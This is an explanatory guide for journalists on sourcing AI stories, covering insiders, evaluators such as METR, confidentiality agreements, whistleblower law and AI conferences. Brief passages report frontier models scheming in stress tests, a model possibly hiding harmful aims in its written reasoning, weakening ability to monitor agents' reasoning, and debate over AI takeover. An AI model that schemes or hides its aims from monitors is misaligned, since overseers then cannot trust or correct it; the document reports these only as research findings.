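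Reporters who rely on a company's account can miss the story. When Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026, most coverage led with the company raising its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same report disclosed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months.

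### Employees and data workers

Employees know what their own team did and what people argued about. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, so few people are better placed to explain how those reports came about. He resigned in October 2026 with an essay that Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes at length. But current staff usually own shares and want to keep their jobs. Former staff may have joined a rival or want to justify leaving, and what they know goes out of date within months. A reporter should ask whether a source saw something firsthand or heard about it, then look for confirmation in a document or from a second person who didn't hear it from the first.

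Sources can honestly answer a different question from the one a reporter needs answered. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed these answers and considered them very weak evidence. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, people had answered informal polls with little effort, and one person working faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR estimated a speedup of about two times for the company. A reporter who had interviewed only a few enthusiastic engineers might well have published the higher figure.

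Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism told the Reuters Institute conference that public information is scarce and that she relies on the laborious work of developing sources. She often starts with a technology company's lowest-paid workers, who label data and moderate content. Other reporters tend to overlook these workers, who may be more willing to talk than better-paid colleagues. They can describe the tasks, the pay and the material they had to look at, but they rarely know what the company did with their work. Many have a grievance about pay, but their accounts can still be accurate. Reporters can check those accounts against payslips, written task instructions and interviews with several workers who don't know one another.

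### Evaluators and academics

Outside evaluators test models or inspect a company's safety work, and some see data that no journalist will. In October 2026, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* describes how METR's questions during an earlier review exposed a misunderstanding inside Anthropic about whether its training might lead a model to hide harmful aims in its written reasoning.

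Evaluators need companies to keep inviting them. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it says on its website that companies have given it access and tokens, which amount to free use of their models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators published, and that some existing contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its dealings and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full reports.

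Anthropic's evaluators now have differing rights to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest tier of access, needs permission. METR can publish without it, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. A reporter should therefore ask an evaluator whether the company could have stopped the report and what it changed. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, says that OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face break-in, though the researchers said its main conclusions remained.

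Someone who works for an evaluator may also be speaking only for themselves. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and calculated that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher there gets done. According to a note at the top, this is Thomas Kwa's opinion and others at METR disagree, so a journalist would be wrong to write "METR found."

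Academics don't need a company's permission to publish, and they are often the best people to explain why a method is weak. But most can test only public models, which may be months behind the ones inside the companies. They can also have industry grants, consulting work or an old prediction to defend. A reporter can read what a professor has published on the exact question in half an hour and learn more from it than from the professor's job title. Kao recommends working with academics and think tanks to fill the gaps in companies' thin reporting. Akshat Rathi, a climate journalist at Bloomberg, considers it a red flag when an AI story cites no experts.

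### Policy staff and critics

People who work on legislation know what a clause is for and who tried to remove it, but they also want the bill to pass or fail, and want credit afterwards. Nathan Calvin is a lawyer at Encode, a nonprofit that helped draft California's AI transparency law, SB 53. In an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin recalls laughing out loud at OpenAI's claim that it had worked to improve the bill. In a reply to Calvin reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Reporters can check such claims against companies' letters to legislatures and the dated amendments, and with the sponsor's staff, who remember who asked for what.

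Critics often know a company's public record better than its press office does, and unhappy employees bring them information. But critics also have donors, campaigns and a need for attention, which give them reasons to present what they know in the worst light. Reporters can best check the complaints by putting each one to the company separately. Calvin listed nine things that Anthropic did in the past year. By Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei called four of them ordinary business, accepted that Anthropic could have handled three better, and defended the other two as necessary flexibility. Calvin and Amodei mostly agreed about what had happened and disagreed about what it meant, which makes their dispute much easier to write about.

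### What keeps people quiet

A confidentiality agreement forbids people to reveal company information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticize the company, even without revealing secrets. An engineer bound by both can't publish a worrying test result or say that her old employer is careless.

Confidentiality agreements are routine, but OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements caused a scandal in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised. OpenAI said it would not take back the shares, dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the agreement also bound the company. Former staff still had to keep the company's information confidential.

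OpenAI fired three safety researchers shortly before they went public in October 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he communicated with METR, and that it gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. It also said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

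Nobody outside OpenAI can tell yet who is right. Korbak says OpenAI gave his contact with METR as the reason for firing him, but he believes it fired him for warning, over several months, that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. A story should attribute both points to him and keep them separate, because "fired for talking to METR" would misstate even his own account. The researchers told OpenAI's safety committees that the firings had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). That could be true whatever the reason for the firings.

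### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

Legal pressure can also reach people who never worked for a company. In 2025 Elon Musk was suing OpenAI to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit business. OpenAI used that case to send subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, to organisations that had criticised it. At least seven organisations received them, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included Encode, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

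*OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports that OpenAI asked for all communications about Musk and for information on the groups' donors. A sheriff served Calvin his subpoena at home. Calvin said on X that it also covered his messages about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

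Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, said the company was examining whether newly active groups had coordinated with Musk and who had funded their campaigns, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI's Subpoenas Draw Backlash From Nonprofits in Musk Lawsuit*. That is a fair thing to ask about an opponent in court, especially a very rich one, but it explains the questions about donors better than the demand for messages about a state law. Six of the groups had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief and denied any contact with Musk. Some of the groups were harsher about Musk's companies than about OpenAI. The recipients called the subpoenas intimidation, and Calvin described the episode as the most stressful period of his professional life. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October, but the subpoenas still worried other charities months later, according to The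 Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

This matters to reporters because employees who won't call a journalist sometimes confide in an advocacy group. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another recipient, said OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee the group had spoken to. A reporter who promises a source anonymity should ask who else has the same information in their email.

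### What the law protects

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025), and the law took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain disclosures or using contracts to suppress them. METR's guide to frontier AI laws (2026), written for people who work at the companies, describes two protections.

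In this law, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. California-based employees whose jobs include assessing or managing risk may report a specific and substantial danger from such a risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their supervisors or colleagues with authority over risk. All California-based employees may report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, including a false statement about catastrophic risk, to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague who can investigate.

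Neither list includes journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. An employee who tells a newspaper about a real danger may have no protection under SB 53, and the law does not cover a data labeller working overseas for a contractor. Reporters should never tell a source that the law protects them.

Whistleblower protections differ elsewhere. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists them among the differences between California's law and New York's RAISE Act. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it creates confidential reporting channels. METR's guide points out that one provision of the Illinois law bars retaliation for disclosing a violation in good faith without saying who may receive the disclosure, so it may cover disclosures to journalists. That reading is untested,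 and the provision takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the EU, the general Whistleblowing Directive covers employees under EU-law contracts, and the European AI Office accepts reports online.

METR advises people to see a lawyer before disclosing anything, and many whistleblowing lawyers offer free consultations. A reporter can tell a source this at their first meeting. The source may then decide not to talk, which is frustrating but much better than the source talking first and learning afterwards what their contract said.

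### The case for talking, and the objections

Some journalists on this beat have tried to persuade AI safety researchers to talk to them. Researchers whose work matters only if companies, officials or voters act on it can reach all three through the press. Stories about chatbots feeding users' delusions reached OpenAI's investors and staff, and pressure from either group can change what a company does. If researchers won't talk, reporters on deadline will still call the press office and the lobbyists. A single quote can also change a story, as it did in a CNN article about a suicide involving ChatGPT, where an anonymous former OpenAI employee connected the case to the company's wider approach to safety.

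Some people take jobs at AI companies partly because they think they could blow the whistle if things went wrong. Doing so is hard, but it would be easier if they had already had a harmless conversation with a journalist, for instance at a workshop.

Many researchers' main objection to interviews is that journalists will misquote them. One sceptic compared an interview to typing true statements into a program that publishes the opposite of one in ten, and asked whether that counts as honest. The usual answer is that reporters hate printing errors and seldom reverse what a source said. Their errors tend to be in passages nobody checks closely, such as a hurried explanation of how a language model works. This seems right about plain mistakes, but it's a weaker answer to selective quotation, which can mislead readers even when every sentence is accurate. Even defenders of the press concede that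 coverage of data centres' water use has sometimes misled readers this way.

Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing a reporter who has covered the subject for a while and by agreeing on quotes as well as terms. Often the two talk on background first and then agree which sentences the reporter may print under the researcher's name. Some newsrooms will read quotes back so the source can correct errors, and others refuse, so it is best to ask before the interview. With the other's consent, either side can record the interview and keep a copy. It also helps to put the caveat in the same sentence as the finding, as in "In a lab test with the safeguards off, the model did this," because it is then hard to cut the caveat without somebody noticing.

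### Writing from a redacted report

When people won't talk, reporters turn to documents, but companies decide much of what those contain. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. Incident reports go to the state, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that they are exempt from the state's public records law.

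Outside reviews have gaps as well. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, says the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) tries to mark where nonpublic evidence influenced a conclusion. These statements are short and usually near the front, and a reporter should read them before the findings.

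Unpublished evidence mattered a great deal in October 2026, when METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A headline saying that an outside evaluator agreed with Anthropic would have been true but would have left out most of the news. METR's May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report had also found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its staff survey included too few people.

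For the November report, METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 staff, and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with significant uncertainty. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that it submitted roughly 100 pages and that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say that evidence had been redacted and whether a finding depended on it, but not what the evidence was.

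ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. That may well be true, but the explanation also suits Anthropic, which is about to sell shares.

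A journalist working from such a report can state as fact what access METR had, what it concluded and that Anthropic removed evidence. The estimate should be attributed to METR, as in this sentence: "METR, which saw internal data that Anthropic would not let it publish, estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times." The qualification "on well-specified tasks" is easy to leave out. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story, opens with the claim that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly and gives the qualification further down.

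It would be wrong to write "METR proved" or "independently confirmed", because no third party can repeat the work. Even the published evidence is only partly checkable. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only with scores from unreleased models. Mowshowitz also thinks METR was hinting at a stronger case than it could print. A reporter can quote that as an interpretation but shouldn't guess what the redactions cover, unless the evaluator says which way the missing evidence points, as METR did in October. Infobae handled this well in an ordinary news story, which gave the redactions their own subheading and told readers that they had to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

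### Assembling sources for one story

Suppose a company announces that its new model can do the work of a junior AI researcher, and an editor wants a story in two days.

1. Break the announcement into separate questions, such as what the model did in tests, whether it has changed how the company's staff work, and what it would mean for jobs. Few people can answer all of them.
2. Before calling anyone, read the documents that came with the release and look up what the company predicted or promised last time.
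3. For each question, write down who could have seen the answer. Contact workers who graded the model's output, as well as researchers and evaluators, and leave the people who only heard about it until later.
4. Test whether each person's expertise fits the question. Ask what they have done themselves that bears on it, and how they would have found out if they were wrong. Robinson can explain how OpenAI wrote its safety reports, but that doesn't make him an authority on the odds of human extinction, which by Mowshowitz's account is not his main worry anyway. Max Kasy, an Oxford economist, told the Reuters Institute's conference that an exponential explosion in AI was unlikely with current methods. Kasy is a strong source on who profits from AI and who controls it. On the pace of progress, a reporter would also want someone who has measured it.
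5. Ask everyone who pays them, what they have signed, and whether anyone could have stopped them from saying this.
6. Find somebody who knows as much as the best source and disagrees.
7. Send the company each specific claim, with enough time to answer it.
8. Go through the draft and note who saw each thing first-hand. Where a claim depends on one person, or on evidence that readers can't see, say so in the same sentence or cut it.

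## Workshops and conferences where reporters meet researchers and officials

A reporter with two days to find sources for a story mostly calls people they already know. Reporters can get to know researchers and officials at a convening, an organised meeting of people from different fields. In an interview, the reporter usually needs something by a deadline, and the source knows it. At a meeting that lasts a day or a weekend, nobody has to produce a quote, so the reporter can ask what a term means or why two people who have read the same paper disagree about it.

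The other guests often work in fields where technology reporters seldom look for sources. In Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve* (2025), Sabrina Ross, who works on privacy and AI policy at Meta, described an afternoon at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley. She talked to someone convinced that the future of education belonged to AI agents and, moments later, to the head of the American Federation of Teachers.

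Reporters can also hear experts correct one another, which they would miss if they interviewed only one. At the same conference, a senior official from an AI company said that AI models were writing 90% of the code at one frontier company, and that the companies were already replacing some entry-level technical jobs with agents. Eli Pariser recounts in *What I Saw Around The Curve* that another participant called this a bit of a canard. This person said that the jobs were rigid and well specified, and that AI companies underestimate how hard it will be to adapt models elsewhere because they know better than anyone how to adapt them to their own needs.

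### A workshop for journalists only

On November 17, 2025, FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, partnered with the Tarbell Center to hold a workshop in Washington for journalists only. The Tarbell Center funds AI reporting and is close to the AI safety movement, according to Tani's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026). FAR.AI described the workshop as half a day long in its event listing, *Journalism Workshop* (2025), but as a day-long conversation in its account of the sessions, *When AGI Arrives, Will Journalists Be Ready?* (2025). A full day seems more likely, since the account describes ten sessions and reaches the afternoon only after the fourth. The account is in the past tense but is dated November 16, the day before the workshop. Either the date is wrong or somebody wrote the account from the programme, so it is a better guide to what the speakers planned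 to argue than to what they said.

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, began with three ways of looking at AGI timelines and why experts disagree so much about them. The economists Anton Korinek and Ioana Marinescu then discussed jobs. Korinek argued that earlier technologies destroyed some jobs but created others that only people could do, whereas AGI could do the new jobs too. Scott Singer argued that the United States has strong security reasons to coordinate carefully with China on the risks of frontier AI, even while the two compete for customers. Saif Khan, formerly of the Commerce Department, reviewed the export controls on AI chips under Presidents Biden and Trump.

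The afternoon was more technical. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI explained how an AI system can end up pursuing goals its makers didn't intend, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic presented unpublished research on when this happens during training. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI described tests for "scheming", in which a model appears helpful while secretly pursuing its own goals. Frontier models misbehaved in these stress tests, but Wolfe emphasised that the conditions weren't typical of ordinary use. Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist, was less worried in the near term about AI inventing new bioweapons than about chatbots helping unskilled people repeat old weapons programmes or obtain existing pathogens. Private companies that do complex biological tasks for customers add to that danger.

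Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, drew on his own RAISE Act to explain why states were regulating AI without waiting for Congress. The day closed with Hashim in conversation with Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden. Of the four speakers whom FAR.AI invited for their government experience, only Bores still held office. The others could probably speak more freely as a result, but reporters who hoped to meet officials from the current administration had to do so elsewhere.

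Everything was on background unless a speaker chose to go on the record, and speakers were supposed to announce their choice before they began. During meals and breaks, the speaker and the journalist were both responsible for checking whether they were on the record. FAR.AI promised recordings of some on-the-record sessions but did not list them. A reporter can quote FAR.AI's published summary of Korinek's argument, attributing it to FAR.AI, but would need to know that Korinek had chosen to speak on the record before quoting him from notes taken in the room.

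Journalism organisations also run their own training. The Pulitzer Center's *Reporting on AI Intensive* (2026) was a seven-hour online workshop over three days in October for technology reporters in Asian time zones, with interpretation into Indonesian. It taught technical concepts and ways to cover AI. Reporters probably made fewer contacts at Anthropic than they would have at an in-person workshop in Washington, but those in Jakarta could attend without flying there.

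### The Curve

The Curve is a conference where journalists mix with the other attendees. For the first edition, in November 2024, the organisers planned for 150 people, most of them invited, according to The Curve's *Transformative AI discourse in >280 characters*, and 220 came. The next year they planned for 250 and got about 350. The third edition, in October 2026, again drew a few hundred. The Golden Gate Institute for AI, the nonprofit that hosts it, encourages people to skip sessions to talk to one another. Most talks lead into office hours with the speaker, and the venue, a cluster of converted houses, stays open late into the night.

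Many sessions put speakers with opposing views on the same stage. In 2025 Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a "normal technology" that society will adopt slowly, appeared with *AI 2027*'s lead author. Both expected rapid progress in the short term and saw a wide gap between what AI does in a lab and what it does in the world. They disagreed about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Kapoor's side thought that was a long way off, if it ever happened. A joint session like this is more useful to a reporter than two separate interviews because it shows which part of the disagreement matters.

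Journalists speak at these events as well as listen. Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, debated the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris over whether a superintelligent system could take over the world. Pariser found Lee's argument compelling: intelligence alone isn't enough, since the world is chaotic and other, slightly less capable AIs would be watching for trouble.

Jack Clark of Anthropic gave the closing talk that year and said he was afraid of what self-improving models might do. The first question from the audience was why he was building them. Clark replied that a company at the frontier could see the dangers, publish them and so push governments to regulate. He also admitted that publishing them might expose Anthropic to lawsuits. Pariser thought Clark was sincere, and that the plan was one of the wildest ideas he had ever heard. He compared it to founding an oil company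 to be open about the harm that oil does.

Participants came away with different impressions. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who expects slower progress than many there did, complained in Interconnects' *Thoughts on The Curve* that nobody was talking about how the models worked or how companies trained them, and that everyone was convinced AGI was coming soon. He overstated the agreement, since he also had good arguments there with people who took his doubts seriously. Joe Allen, who covers transhumanism for Steve Bannon's *War Room* and is largely hostile to AI, called the conference "an incubator for ideological mutants" and admitted he enjoyed it. In Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve*, Hashim, who moderated Clark's talk, compared leaving the conference to coming back from the Moon. Attendees had been asking whether democracy would survive an AI boom, while people outside were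 asking whether the market would survive an AI crash.

The mood was darker in 2026. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes people who were friendly on the surface but felt "fear and dread bordering on panic" underneath. The Hugging Face break-in had made one leader at an AI company substantially more worried about losing control. Most people Pariser spoke with seemed to accept a scenario in which AI agents set the research agenda at AI companies by the end of 2027. Toner thought a minimal form of superintelligence might take five to ten years, and many others expected it sooner.

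In one debate on slowing AI development, one side wanted Congress to pass legislation urgently, and the other relied mainly on liability and insurance. Pariser doubted the insurance plan because legal risk takes so long to appear, and with social media it took more than 15 years. A reporter covering a bill on the subject would have heard both arguments and Pariser's objection in one session.

### Policy conferences

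Some meetings are mainly for connecting technical people with government, and journalists are a smaller part of the audience or absent. FAR.AI runs Technical Innovations for AI Policy in Washington with three think tanks: the Foundation for American Innovation, the Center for a New American Security and RAND. The first meeting, in spring 2025, drew more than 150 people, according to FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy* (2025). The second, in March 2026, drew over 200.

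The talks are narrower than those at The Curve and often more useful for a specific story. FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026) summarises one by Anka Reuel of Stanford on why tests of AI agents often can't support the decisions that officials base on them. In Reuel's example, an agent that screens people for benefits has a reported accuracy of 90%, but its true accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 100% once uncertainty is included. Ben Bucknall of Oxford pointed out that chatbot users can't reliably tell which version of a model answered them, or whether it is the same one as yesterday. This is also a problem for reporters whose stories depend on a chatbot's answer.

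Fathom, a nonprofit that develops policy for governing AI, holds the Ashby Workshops at a resort in Virginia. Over 150 people attended in February 2026, according to Fathom's *The Paradoxes of Urgency* (2026). National security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed on a panel that they struggled to convey to officials and the public how fast AI was advancing. Two former White House officials, one from each party, agreed about the stakes but disagreed about how much risk to accept. One thought the evidence of continued progress justified measures such as export controls, while the other wanted policy to stay flexible in case the technology developed differently.

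Ashby also uses exercises, such as a simulated negotiation between the United States and China. Participants concluded that the best time for diplomacy might be when America is ahead, because China then has the most to gain from talking. Before real talks begin, a reporter can use such an exercise to learn which arguments American officials and advisers find persuasive, although it doesn't predict what Beijing would do.

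### Getting in and agreeing terms

Ashby is invitation-only. Transformer, which Tarbell publishes, advertised a limited number of places at the FAR.AI workshop about a month beforehand. Journalists apply to The Curve the same way as everyone else, whether or not they plan to write about it, and those who get in wear a press badge by default, according to the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve* (2026). An individual ticket for 2026 cost $450 for early applicants and $1,200 for late ones, and institutions paid more. The price included seven meals, and people who couldn't afford it could ask for a discount or, rarely, help with travel. An editor should decide whether the newsroom can accept a discount or travel help before the reporter applies.

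The rules vary between meetings, and often between one room and the next.

| | Who attends | Terms | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI and Tarbell workshop | Journalists and invited speakers | On background unless the speaker says otherwise | FAR.AI's summary and some recordings |
| The Curve | A few hundred people whom the organisers select | Some sessions public, others under the Chatham House Rule | Some recordings and many participants' essays |
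| Technical Innovations for AI Policy | Over 200 officials, researchers and technologists | On the record for recorded talks | Recordings and summaries |
| Ashby Workshops | Over 150 invited guests | Chatham House Rule | Fathom's report, with quotes whose speakers agreed |

The Golden Gate Institute runs a track under the Chatham House Rule so that speakers can go beyond their public positions. Reporters are most likely to learn something new when they do, but the most interesting remarks are the hardest to print. Closed sessions can also conflict with an outlet's strict sourcing policy. The Verge, for instance, expects company spokespeople to talk on the record by default, while the FAR.AI workshop started from the opposite default. Hubinger and Wolfe are researchers, not spokespeople, so the policy may not apply to them, but a reporter should ask an editor before the first session.

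Even a reporter wearing a badge needs to agree on the terms of a conversation over dinner. When the talk turns to somebody's employer, it helps to say "I'm a reporter, is this on background?" and to write the answer at the top of the notes, because the terms of dozens of conversations are hard to remember by the end of a weekend.

### From background talk to a printable fact

The easiest way to get permission to attribute a remark is to ask the speaker afterwards. A short message containing the exact sentence works better than a request for another interview, because the source can see what they are agreeing to. Pariser instead left speakers unnamed and offered to add the name of anyone who wanted credit. Fathom printed quotes from Ashby only when the speaker had given explicit consent. Sometimes speakers will repeat their arguments for a recording. *Live from Ashby* (Frazier, Hadfield and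 Freedman, 2026) is a podcast recorded at the workshops that covers new models of regulation, including the criticism that they could lead to a race to the bottom.

If the source refuses, the reporter can treat the remark as a tip and look for the same fact elsewhere. The claims about AI-written code show why this is worth doing. In October 2025, the official at The Curve put the share of AI-written code at 90% for a company that Pariser didn't name. Four months later, Anthropic told Ashby that it did all of its coding with Claude, up from 40–60% five months before, according to Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026). The two accounts are hard to reconcile if the unnamed company was Anthropic but don't conflict if it was another company, and readers can't tell which it was.

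In October 2026, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. That is lower than the figure from Ashby eight months earlier, perhaps because doing all coding with Claude is different from having Claude write all the code. The filing's figure is by far the best of the three to print, because Anthropic specified in the filing what it counted and when, and investors can sue if the figure is wrong. A reporter who heard the remarks at the conferences would still have known what to look for.

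Follow-up also includes checking a source's current employer, which may have changed since the event. Korinek spoke at the journalists' workshop as an academic economist, and the programme for The Curve 2026 listed him under both Anthropic and the University of Virginia. Divyansh Kaushik appeared at an earlier edition of The Curve as a vice president of a consultancy and returned in 2026 as a member of OpenAI's national security policy staff.

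### Who chose the experts, and what they all assume

The organisers of a meeting decide which experts reporters meet there. Toner, Buchanan and Korinek were all on the programmes of the FAR.AI workshop, Ashby 2026 and The Curve 2026. They are good speakers with relevant experience, but reporters already quote a small group of experts far more than the rest, and inviting the same guests to several meetings could make that worse. The published line-up for the journalists' workshop included nobody known mainly for doubting that AGI is near.

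Organisers and sponsors can have their own ideas to promote too. Fathom's 2026 report recommends independent verification organisations, outside bodies that would check AI systems. Fathom was already advocating them, and on its event page, also called *The Ashby Workshops* (2026), it credits the 2025 meeting with helping to launch the model. Ball, whose work helped inspire the idea, was a policy fellow at Fathom and a speaker in 2026. The idea may well be good, but a reporter should describe it as Fathom's proposal, not as the conclusion of 150 leaders. The Golden Gate Institute for AI has offered sponsors packages from $20,000 to $80,000 that include a session at The Curve, so it is worth asking whether anyone paid for a session before writing about it.

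Organisers could reply that every reporter's contact list is also selective, and usually narrower. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* lists Gary Marcus, Kapoor, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang and Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive who defended the subpoenas to nonprofits, among earlier guests. The 2026 programme included union leaders, parents campaigning for child safety and the head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Most reporters couldn't reach such a wide range of people in a month of phone calls. Coverage suffers when a reporter treats the guest list as a representative sample of expert opinion, and calling two qualified people who weren't there helps prevent that.

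Shared assumptions are harder to notice. The Golden Gate Institute explained when it announced *The Curve 2025* (2025) that it selects people who expect AI to be transformative, so the guests' agreement on that point is not evidence for it. Lambert noticed a subtler assumption in many debates, where participants took the order of events in *AI 2027* for granted and argued only about the dates. Several questions on the Washington programme also rested on assumptions. For example, "Should the U.S. race China to AGI?" leaves little room to answer that nobody knows how to build it.

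The people at these meetings may still be right, and in one case they were too cautious. Kapoor and the *AI 2027* author agreed in October 2025 that revenue might reach $60–70 billion a year in 2026. Pariser doesn't specify whose revenue, but by Todd's count OpenAI and Anthropic alone were well past that rate before August.

Political agreement in a small group can also mislead reporters. Leicht's *A Coalition For The Future* describes talk at The Curve in 2025 of a grand bargain, in which safety advocates would get federal rules for frontier models and their opponents would get a law overriding state regulation. Few of the people Leicht spoke to would have refused it. Within weeks the two sides were attacking each other in public again, though some were still negotiating. Understanding the terms on offer would have prepared a reporter well for the fight in Congress, even though a story saying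 a deal was close would have reflected only the mood that weekend.

### Making friends with future subjects

Leicht also wrote that the mood at The Curve tends to draw people in, and that it is easy to feel you are finally hearing a hidden conversation. Toner remembers toasting marshmallows at a firepit while a famous researcher explained his approach to safe superintelligence. One of Pariser's most revealing quotes in 2026 came from a friend at a major AI company, who said the companies had plans for the next 14 months but nobody had a reasonable one after that. People say such things more readily to friends than to strangers, but reporters also find it harder to write a damaging story about a friend.

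Reporters' praise for a conference can also be a problem. The Golden Gate Institute advertised two editions of The Curve with a quote from Kevin Roose, whom it identified with *The New York Times*: "It felt like an event where history was happening." Roose was presumably sincere, but a reporter who covers the people at a conference shouldn't also appear in its advertising. Politely asking the organisers not to use the quote would usually prevent this. The institute also uses reporters' attendance to attract sponsors, telling them they can meet journalists who are "shaping the narrative".

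The usual reply is that political reporters have always had lunch with politicians, and people who know each other can be blunt. The first question to Clark supports this. A reporter who knows how an engineer normally talks may also notice when the engineer starts sounding like the press office. Much of the risk depends on what the reporter does later. If someone they met at a firepit becomes the subject of an investigation, they should tell their editor, and a colleague may need to take over.

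### Whether meetings improve the reporting

Almost all the evidence about these meetings comes from people who organised or enjoyed them. Fathom reports that nine in ten attendees said they would recommend the 2025 Ashby Workshops to a peer, and that nine in ten found immense value in the connections they made. This measures the satisfaction of 180 invited guests, most of whom weren't there to report. FAR.AI says journalists left the workshop it organised with deeper insights and more sources. Gleeson, in *AI's Role in Modern Society*, praises the sophisticated conversations at Ashby. *Reflections on The Curve* collects thoughts that the organisers requested from a few of the 350 attendees, none of whom mentions a news story that the conference improved.

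Some articles clearly came out of these meetings. After The Curve in 2025, Lee wrote *AI Skeptics and AI Boosters are Both Wrong*, about what he saw as the main divide in the debate. Nobody appears to have tested whether attending a conference made his article, or any other journalist's, more accurate.

Testing whether a workshop improves coverage would be fairly simple. The FAR.AI workshop had limited places, so the organisers could compare the journalists they admitted with similar applicants they turned away, or draw lots among those who qualified. Readers who didn't know who had attended could then score both groups' stories from the year before and the year after. They could count independent sources and corrections, and check whether each story defined AGI and kept the researchers' caveats. The Coxon resignation changed AI coverage everywhere in 2026, so without a comparison group,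 those changes would look like effects of the workshop. A few dozen journalists would be too few for a firm answer, so several workshops would have to pool their results.

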